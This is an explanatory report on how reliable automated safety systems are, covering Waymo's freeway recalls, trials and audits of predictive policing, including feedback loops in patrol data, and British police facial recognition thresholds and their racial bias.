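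This fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other cities. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

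On 19 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. A second recall that day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view. Waymo had already completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

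Waymo's reliable measure in both spring and autumn was to keep its cars off the freeway. Such a limit works even before anyone understands the fault, while a software fix requires engineers to have found every important cause. Flooded roads and closed lanes also vary widely, so a model can learn from seven recorded mistakes and still fail at the next lane closure.

### Fast correction and shared faults

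The main argument for updating a fleet is that a correction can be applied to every car. A driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may be more careful afterwards, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days, and the flood restrictions show that a simple limit can reach every car within a day.

Identical cars share the same software faults, so they are likely to react alike to the same badly placed cones. Human drivers make mistakes at road works too, but seven of them would rarely make the same one on the same day.

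Releasing a version in stages limits the damage from common faults. Suppose Waymo gives a new version to 5 percent of its cars for two weeks, in which they drive about 400,000 miles. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 miles will appear about 40 times, and engineers can stop the release. A fault that shows up once in a million miles has a 67 percent chance of not appearing. Once the full fleet has the new version, that fault will occur about four times a week. The school-bus fault was probably one of the rarer ones, since it led to 12 citations in roughly 14 million miles, although some cases will have gone unrecorded.

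On city streets, the benefits have so far been much larger than the harms. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, in a period that includes the school-bus fault. But this record covers only past versions, so it puts no limit on the harm that a worse fault in the next version could do before anyone noticed it. The case for freeways is weaker because Waymo's comparison does not cover them and the company recalled its cars twice in five months for entering closed lanes.

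If each car learned from its own trips, the cars would be less likely to share a fault, but one car's miles would not be evidence of another's safety. In spring 2026 each of Waymo's cars drove about 1,000 miles a week. Driving 14 million miles without a serious injury would show that the cars have a lower rate of serious injuries than human drivers. The fleet can cover that distance in just under four weeks, but a single car with its own version of the software would need more than 250 years.

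## Does crime prediction work, and what does it learn from police data?

Crime records are less complete than records of driverless taxi crashes. A crash is recorded wherever it happens, but officers find some crimes only where they patrol. If police use a forecast to decide where to patrol, that forecast also influences the data for the next one.

### Forecasting places and scoring people

Place-based prediction estimates where crime is likely during the next shift or month so that police can patrol there. Person-based scoring estimates how likely someone is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. A wrong forecast about a place mostly wastes patrol time, but a wrong score can lead police to visit someone at home.

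The best-known place-based system, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), uses a formula from earthquake research. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimate the rate of crime in square n at time t as

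λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. θ is the number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers on average, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. For example, suppose a square has a background rate of one burglary every 50 days, or 0.02 per day, and that θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day. A burglary there adds 0.02 to the rate, which doubles it, and the increase then halves every seven days.

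At four o'clock each morning, the program re-estimated these numbers from the previous 365 days of crime reports and ranked the squares. Because the process was automatic, it was closer to in-service learning than to a periodic update.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared the program with police analysts, who chose the same number of squares by hand. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, officers never saw either set of squares, so patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on days when officers had the other method's map. The table shows the percentage of crimes that fell inside each method's squares.

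| Method | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random squares | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Squares with most crimes in last 3 days | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Squares with most crimes in last 7 days | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Analyst | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Program | 9.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The program predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, although it missed more than 90 percent. Its advantage may come more from using older crime records than from the aftershocks. In Southwest, 97 percent of its squares were the same the next day and 62 percent were the same a month later, so it was mostly marking places with lasting crime problems. A plain map of the past year's crimes would do that too, but the researchers compared the program only with maps of crimes from the last few days. They do cite earlier work in which statistical models outperformed ordinary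 hot-spot maps for robbery and homicide.

A trial in three Los Angeles police divisions tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. Each day, each division used either the program's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. Officers did not know there were two kinds of map, and patrolled the marked squares in their free time. Over 510 days, the researchers compared the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars with the time officers spent in the squares. With the program's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent. The estimated reduction with the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

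The 7.4 percent is a reduction compared with no patrols in the squares. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with the analysts' maps. Results for the program's and analysts' maps differed by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the trial does not show that the program's maps prevented more crime. In the Foothill division, where officers had each map for 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the program's days and 347 on the analyst's, but a benefit of several percent could go undetected in counts this small.

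Even the comparison with no patrols is uncertain, because the divisions chose the map at random but not the amount of patrol. Officers have less free time on days with many crimes, so days with less patrol would have more crime even if patrols prevented none.

Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of the five had founded it. The other two authors worked for the police forces in the trial. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising".

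### Trials by independent researchers

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own crime forecasts. Three districts, chosen at random from six, received maps of blocks where a statistical model gave at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. All six had money for overtime patrols. RAND, a US research organisation, evaluated the trial and found no significant difference in crime between the two groups.

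Two of the districts with forecasts had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. The effect disappeared as the police put in fewer hours, which suggests that the patrols mattered more than the forecasts. These two districts, unlike the third, also used officers who did not have to answer routine calls. With so few districts, the trial could have missed a real benefit. RAND also says the forecasts may have added too little to what ordinary maps already showed. The predicted hot spots changed so little that the police re-estimated the model only once a month.

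In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020), Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues tested how officers should use crime forecasts. The software, HunchLab, predicted which squares on a map were at risk, using past crimes along with data such as household income, the density of housing and bus stops, and the distance to the nearest school. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four equal groups. In the first group, commanders told officers about the predicted squares at the start of the shift. The second group also had a marked police car that did little except patrol the squares, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth group policed as usual.

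In the three months devoted to property crime, squares with marked cars had 31 percent less crime than expected. The other two approaches made no meaningful difference. In the three months devoted to violent crime, none of the approaches helped.

The squares were so small that few crimes happened in them. A trial needs about 140 crimes in the squares without extra patrols to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 31 percent reduction. With three squares in each of five districts for 90 shifts, each square would have to average about one crime every ten shifts. CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia programme "No Effects". Ratcliffe and colleagues did not compare HunchLab's squares with squares from an ordinary map, so even a clear reduction would have been evidence for marked cars rather than for the software.

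The Netherlands was the first country to introduce place-based crime prediction nationwide. Its Crime Anticipation System began in Amsterdam as a way for police to send officers where and when they were most needed. The Dutch police academy evaluated trials of the system in 2017 and found no clear reduction in crime.

Strong evidence on whether crime prediction works is rare. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 studies that used several sources of data to predict where crime would happen, and only six had tested prediction in real police work. Five of the six reported some benefit, usually for particular crimes and kinds of patrol, but studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Some of the six involved little prediction in the modern sense. One ranked places by the number of emergency calls and tailored the policing to each place.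 Another 134 studies tested a model on old crime data, and 130 of these reported favourable results. The review leaves out systems that use only police crime records, such as PredPol, and its search ended in September 2022.

### Scores for people

In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people a statistical model had rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The model used networks of people police had arrested together. District commanders received the names and decided what to do about them.

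Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers think some officers may have used the list, which was meant to prevent violence, to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the additional arrests could lead a later version of the model to rate the same people as even higher risk.

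Even a good model could have done little to reduce the number of killings. Saunders and colleagues note that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might have a 1 percent risk each year. At that rate, about four of the 426 people would be involved in a homicide each year. Preventing half of these would save two lives. That would be worthwhile, but the drop would be impossible to detect in a city with hundreds of homicides a year.

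Police also use risk scores for decisions such as how to protect a victim of domestic violence. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies of 28 such tools, covering 256,125 people. The tools' discrimination, meaning how well they separated cases where the predicted outcome occurred from cases where it didn't, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 depending on the outcome, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was lowest, at 0.64, for tools that predict violence between partners.

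Suppose 20 percent of a group will be violent again, and the tool's threshold is set so that it flags half of those people. At 0.64, it will also flag about 31 percent of the rest, if the scores of people who will be violent again and of those who won't follow bell curves of equal width. Only 29 percent of the people it flags will then be violent again, compared with 20 percent of the whole group. This helps somewhat in deciding whom to visit first, but it is a poor reason to detain anyone.

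Burghart's *Risk assessment at the policing stage* reports that tools did notably better in studies by their own developers than in independent ones, and that hardly any study examined calibration. An officer who reads that a person has a 30 percent risk therefore usually has no evidence that about 30 percent of people given that figure offend. Ryland and colleagues conclude that there is little support for routine use of the existing tools, although some newer ones perform well.

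### An audit in Plainfield, New Jersey

Crime forecasts are hard to check against later crime because police act on them. If a patrol goes to a predicted place and nothing happens, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. Sepsis models have the same problem when their alerts lead to treatment.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* avoided this problem by studying a city that had largely ignored its forecasts. The news organisation had found Geolitica's predictions for dozens of cities on an unprotected server. Of 38 police departments, only Plainfield's supplied enough data on where officers had gone. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted places between February and December 2018, and the department said those visits were coincidences. The Markup removed those 129 predictions and compared the other 23,631 with the crimes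 reported to police.

The Markup counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the square during the nearly 12-hour shift. It used squares 600 feet wide, slightly larger than Geolitica's, to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

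These rates make the software look worse than it was. Geolitica made about 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, only 1.4 percent of predictions would have been correct. As a share of crimes, the software predicted 34 of the 336, or 10 percent.

The table compares the number of correct predictions with the number expected from squares chosen at random. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so each of The Markup's squares is about 0.2 percent of the city.

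| Type of crime | Predictions | Correct | Expected from random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and serious assault | 5,722 | 32 | about 3 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | at least 8 | about 4 |

The software's forecasts of robbery and assault were about 12 times as good as chance. The Markup describes the software as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which may be fair for burglary.

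A better test would compare the forecasts with a simple hot-spot map, which The Markup did not do. It does cite a study of Seattle in which half of all crime reported over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the blocks. Choosing squares from blocks like those would be about 11 times as good as chance, without any learning software. Officers may therefore have learned little from Plainfield's robbery forecasts. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

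### How patrols shape the record

If police send patrols where crime has been recorded, and record crime only where they patrol, small differences in recorded crime between districts can grow. For example, a patrol might have a 10 percent chance of recording a crime in district A and an 11 percent chance in district B, because B has slightly more crime. In the first year, the police divide their patrols equally. B then has 1.1 times as many records as A, or 52 percent of the total, which is its true share of crime.

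In the second year, the police divide their patrols in proportion to those records. B now gets 1.1 times as many patrols as A, and each has 1.1 times the chance of recording a crime, so B ends up with 1.21 times as many records. If the police repeat this every year, the ratio after t years is

records in B / records in A = 1.1^t

| Year | B's share of records | B's true share of crime |
|---|---|---|
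| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 25 | 92% | 52% |
| 50 | 99% | 52% |

The police in this example treat the number of records as the amount of crime, without allowing for the number of patrols that produced those records. Nobody is prejudiced or makes a mistake in recording.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general result with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a past record, and its colour shows which of two districts the record came from. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls eventually approaches 100 percent. If the crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level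 influenced by the starting numbers, so the police never learn that the rates are the same.

The proof does not establish how long this takes. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, old records slow the process down. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the second district typically reaches two thirds of the balls only after about 300,000 records. The yearly example goes much faster because the police discard everything older than a year. PredPol also used a limited window of past data. A short window helps a system keep up with drift, but it also speeds up this feedback loop.

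Past records can also be badly wrong from the start. Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7. Based on health surveys, estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The first area therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. In the urn simulation, all patrols eventually went to the first area, although it had only 61 percent of the two areas' estimated drug use.

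The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, they have less of it to record in the areas they visit, which pushes later patrols elsewhere. Deterrence could slow or stop the feedback loop, depending on how strong the effect is.

### Weighting records by the chance of a visit

The police can correct the records if they know how likely a patrol was to visit each district. If a share p of N patrols goes to a district, and each patrol there has a chance λ of recording a crime, the expected number of records is N · p · λ. Dividing by p gives N · λ, which varies between districts only with the crime rate.

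For example, if 900 of 1,000 patrols go to district A and 100 go to district B, and 10 percent of patrols in each district record a crime, the police record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the chance that a patrol visits that district gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s for samples in which some people were more likely to be chosen than others.

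Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records at random. They drop 90 percent of the records from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves about nine from each. The prediction software doesn't have to change, because the police only filter its input. In their simulations, both the urn and PredPol settled around the true shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

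The corrected figure for B is based on only ten records, so its typical error is about 32 percent, compared with 11 percent for A. If B had received ten patrols instead of 100, the police would expect only one record, and with no patrols there would be no records to weight. The police therefore have to keep patrolling places that look quiet, just as a gambler has to keep trying machines that seem to pay less.

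PredPol's normal output did not meet this condition. In the Los Angeles trial it listed the 20 highest-ranked squares, so lower-ranked squares had no chance of being listed. Ensign and colleagues had to randomize the choice of district in their simulation before the correction could work. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to record a given crime in both districts. If they search more people in one district, weighting by visits does not remove the difference.

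### Crimes that victims report

Vendors reply that their systems learn mainly from crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, and victims can call the police wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues extended the urn to include such reports. If x is the final share of records from district A, w the weight given to victims' reports, and a and b the crime rates in the two districts, x solves

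(1 − w)(b − a) · x² − [(1 − w)(b − a) + w(a + b)] · x + w · a = 0

The table shows the resulting share for the district with more crime, first for the rates of 10 and 11 percent and then for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime.

| Weight on victims' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Two Oakland areas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% (true share) | 52% | 57% |

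Giving victims' reports even a small weight prevents runaway feedback, and with equal weights the error is only 1 to 3 percentage points. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely, and in their simulations PredPol still seemed prone to feedback with many reports included. But by the formula Ensign and colleagues use, the vendors' reply is largely right if victims report crime at the same rate everywhere and regardless of patrols.

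Victims do not all report crime at the same rate. The Markup cites official US figures showing that only 41 percent of victims of violent crime told the police, and that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to do so than White and richer ones. If two districts have equal crime but residents report 60 percent of it in one and 40 percent in the other, the first will get 60 percent of the patrols. This error does not grow over time, but weighting by visits does not correct it.

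Patrols can also affect how much crime people report. More officers on the street may make crimes easier to report, which would restore some of the feedback. Harsh policing may have the opposite effect. The Markup mentions a study of New York in which residents of neighbourhoods where police used more force made fewer calls to the city's general helpline.

The reply is therefore strongest for car theft, which owners usually report, and weakest for drug offences, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. The Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the Oakland simulations of drug crime provide little evidence of how PredPol behaved in that trial. A department that feeds drug arrests into the same kind of software has much more reason for concern.

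### Accuracy, effect and fairness

An accurate forecast has no effect on crime if nobody uses it, and it can also lead to unfair policing. In a 2021 investigation, The Markup found that Geolitica's software disproportionately sent patrols to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents across 38 jurisdictions. This finding alone does not show that the forecasts were wrong, because reported crime may also have been higher there. But even if the forecasts were accurate, the patrols could still have been unfair to residents, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

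The effects of prediction also depend on what officers do when they arrive. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that police are "a service with potential negative consequences", so sending them where no crime occurs can do harm. One study cited by The Markup found that Black and Latino boys stopped by police were more distressed afterwards and later committed more offences. But in Indianapolis, patrols guided by data on crime and drug overdoses reduced violent crime without a disproportionate rise in arrests of minorities, according to the 2024 review. The Markup also found that, across 11 departments, arrest rates in the predicted places were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

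Some of the unfairness can come from how police use a forecast. If they know that the crime rates in two districts are 10 and 11 percent and always send their only car to the higher one, that district gets every patrol. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52 percent. Better data would not correct this imbalance, because the rule sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference.

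### What police use now

Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had already bought HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it did not buy the code that predicted crime. The Los Angeles police had already ended their contract with Geolitica. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned predictive policing in 2020, and Chicago gave up its list of people at about the same time.

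Police still forecast crime, often with software that also manages patrols. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would use AI to forecast where crime is likely. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, which would make it harder to tell which data depend on where officers have been.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasts of where crime will happen. Britain is outside the EU, and *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* reports that every police force in England and Wales uses a tool called the Active Risk Management System.

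Some cities use the forecasts to improve places rather than to direct patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis that combined crime data with land use found that many serious assaults happened around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This also weakens the feedback loop because, unlike patrols, these changes do not add arrests to the data.

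## How reliable is police facial recognition, and who sets its error rate?

Facial recognition is easier to test than crime forecasting, where the patrols a forecast prompts can change the outcome. A laboratory can run the software on photographs of people whose identity it knows and count the mistakes. British police chiefs received the results of such a test for their national system in 2024, and then had to decide how many mistakes to accept.

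### How software compares two faces

Facial recognition estimates how similar two faces are, as Russell Webster (2026) explains in a summary of a report for the British Parliament. The program finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, often several hundred, none of which on its own stands for a feature such as the width of the nose. Training uses many photographs of each of many people, and adjusts the network's parameters so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones.

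A common way to compare two lists is to scale each so that its squares add up to 1, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the products:

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. If each face had only three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. Each vendor has its own network and scale, so a score of 0.6 in one product may mean something quite different in another.

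The network is normally fixed. Without retraining it, police can add someone to a list of wanted people by storing one more set of numbers, and can change how often the system makes mistakes by moving the threshold above which it reports a match.

### What the threshold does

Suppose that two photographs of the same person score 0.7 on average, photographs of two different people average 0, and both kinds of score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

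| Threshold | True matches missed | Wrong matches per search of 10,000 faces | Wrong matches per search of 19 million faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.003 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 0.00001 | 0.02 |

Raising the threshold here sharply reduces wrong matches but also loses more of the right ones. Real software performs worse than this because relatives and lookalikes produce more high scores than a bell curve predicts, and blurred pictures lower the scores of true matches.

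The number of false matches depends on the size of the database as much as on the threshold. If a comparison between two strangers produces a false match with probability f, a search of N strangers produces N · f false matches on average. Doubling the database therefore doubles the average number of false matches per search, even if the model stays the same.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, facial recognition software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition* reports the 2023 results. At a threshold of 0.6, the software would wrongly match one passer-by in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. Both figures equal one false match in 60 million comparisons. At that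 rate, about 27 percent of searches through 19 million photographs would return at least one wrong face.

### Live cameras and stored photographs

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live use, software compares the faces of everyone who walks past a camera in a public place with a watchlist, a list of people the police want to find. If a similarity score exceeds the threshold, a nearby officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. POST, Parliament's science research office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition in March 2026.

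In a retrospective search, police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the database, every face it returns is wrong. These searches can solve serious cases. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him.

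The watchlist for a live camera is usually far smaller than a national database, which reduces false matches. But the camera scans a great many people, almost none of whom are wanted, and a false match can lead to a police stop within minutes. A retrospective search gives officers time to make other checks, although they may not make them.

### The test of the Police National Database

All British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the algorithm from NPL and published the results in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), when the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned that person's photograph in over 99 percent of searches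 at the setting police used.

The summary is vaguer about mistakes, saying that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Press reports of the full study gave the rate of false positives, which are searches that return someone even though the person in the picture is not in the database. At a lower threshold, the rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites 9.9 percent for Black women.

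The share of leads that are wrong depends on both the error rate and how often the suspect is in the database, so a rate of 5.5 percent does not mean that 5.5 percent of leads are wrong. The table's figures apply if the algorithm finds 99 percent of the suspects who are in the database.

| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Wrong leads if 40% of suspects are in the database | Wrong leads if 10% are |
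|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 5.7% | 27% |
| Black | 5.5% | 7.7% | 33% |

The same software at the same setting could therefore give officers leads that are almost always right for white suspects but wrong a third of the time for Black suspects. An officer who had learned to trust it on white suspects would be badly misled by its leads on Black suspects.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

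A network trained on few faces from some group may be worse at telling them apart, so strangers within that group get higher scores. Even a small shift in scores can cause many more false matches. In the earlier example, strangers scored 0 on average. If strangers in one group score 0.1 on average instead, a threshold of 0.5 gives that group 110 times as many false matches per comparison.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at certain settings the police algorithm, made by Cognitec, produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research showing a similar problem in another company's system, the best performer of March 2025. Its false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men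 between 35 and 50.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 in the example cuts the disadvantaged group's false matches by more than 99 percent. The ratio between the two groups' rates grows to about 290, but both rates are so low that few people in either group would be affected. In 2023, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups with NeoFace at 0.6, but at 0.58 and 0.56 false positives increased, and significantly more of them were of Black people.

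### The higher threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

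The strength of the forces' case depends on how many of the lost leads were right, since losing wrong ones only spared officers wasted work. Figures from London suggest that many were right. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* reports 7,745 searches in the first half of 2025, from which staff passed 3,147 matches to investigating officers, or about 41 per 100 searches. If national searches were similar, a threshold that gave any result for only 14 percent of them must have lost about two thirds of the leads that trained staff would have accepted.

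This is a rough estimate, since the London force may use different software and photographs, and its staff may have accepted some wrong faces. But it suggests that some offenders would have escaped identification under the higher threshold. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, argued that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. The lower threshold mostly benefited victims of crime and the police, while the risk of a false match fell mainly on women and on Black and Asian people.

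The council could have looked for something between the two settings. Let p be the chance that a lead is right, B the benefit of finding the offender and C the harm of investigating an innocent person. Following the lead is worthwhile if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

If a match has a 10 percent chance of being right, acting on it is justified only when the benefit of a correct match is more than nine times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true for a murder but hardly for a stolen bicycle, so police could have kept the lower threshold for serious crimes only.

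The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use at the end of 2025. In the year to March 2026, 74 percent of retrospective searches by British police returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's account of an official inspection. That figure may include other systems, but it is so far above 14 percent that police are very unlikely to have gone back to the strict setting for most searches.

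The police had not told the people who were supposed to supervise them either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published the test, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, knew of no one harmed by the bias, but said this was "more by luck than design".

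### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia for a national face-matching service, and NPL has tested it too. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the algorithm can search very accurately at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between groups.

The Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026 and expected the new algorithm to go into service that year. It is unclear whether police now use it for routine searches. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm police used was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so police were probably using the old one for at least part of the inspection.

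Better software reduces the conflict between finding offenders and avoiding false matches, but police still have to choose a threshold. The Home Office will base the recommended settings partly on NPL's test, and says policing can consider changing them later "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain of too few leads, they could again lower the threshold to a level where error rates differ between groups.

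### What the live trials found

Recent live trials have had very few reported false alerts. On London's railways, police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police used remotely monitored cameras mounted in the street and reported one false alert from almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* cautions that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim.

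The largest of the three trials is in Western Australia, where police use NEC's software. McConvey (2026) reports in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* that they scanned 900,000 faces in the first three months. By November the total was 1.38 million, with nine wrong alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026).

| Trial | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
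|---|---|---|---|
| London railways | over 500,000 | 1 | over 500,000 |
| Croydon | almost 500,000 | 1 | almost 500,000 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,000 | 9 | about 153,000 |

The difference between London and Western Australia could be due to chance. With a single false alert in 500,000 faces, the true rate could be as high as one in 105,000.

All three rates are far lower than the one in 6,000 that NPL found in 2023 for a long watchlist, which would have meant about 83 false alerts in 500,000 faces. Higher thresholds, shorter watchlists and newer software could all help explain the difference. The way police count could also contribute, because nobody finds out whether an alert was right if the officer loses sight of the person in a crowd.

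Police usually publish the number of false alerts per face scanned, which measures how likely the camera is to mistake a passer-by for someone else. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be wrong, which depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose a camera scans 500,000 faces and raises one false alert. If it also correctly flags one wanted person, half of its alerts are wrong, but if it correctly flags nine, only a tenth are.

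| Correct alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 in 500,000 | 10% |
| 499 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |

The camera is equally accurate in every row, but an alert is much less likely to be correct in the first row than in the last. If the false match on London's railways was the trial's only alert, all of its alerts were wrong, even though its false alert rate was very low. Calculating the share of wrong alerts in any of these trials also requires the number of correct alerts, which police should publish alongside the number of faces scanned.

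Neither measure shows how many wanted people the cameras missed. A camera with its threshold set so high that it never raised an alert would have no false alerts. Testers can measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera, but an ordinary deployment does not provide that count. The absence of arrests on the railways may mean that no wanted people passed the cameras, that the cameras missed them, or that officers did not catch them.

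Even a rare mistake matters to the person involved. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, said he was held for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, after live cameras misidentified him. Wilding and Boffey report that he has brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

### When officers trust the match

The Home Office's main defence of the biased algorithm was that people check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer looks again, and under police rules a match counts as intelligence rather than evidence. The protection this gives depends on how well the checks work.

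Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's suggestion too much weight and to neglect evidence against it. It is especially likely here because the software has already selected the faces that look most like the suspect. Any wrong face on the list is therefore hard for a human to rule out too, so the operator's check catches fewer mistakes than an independent one would.

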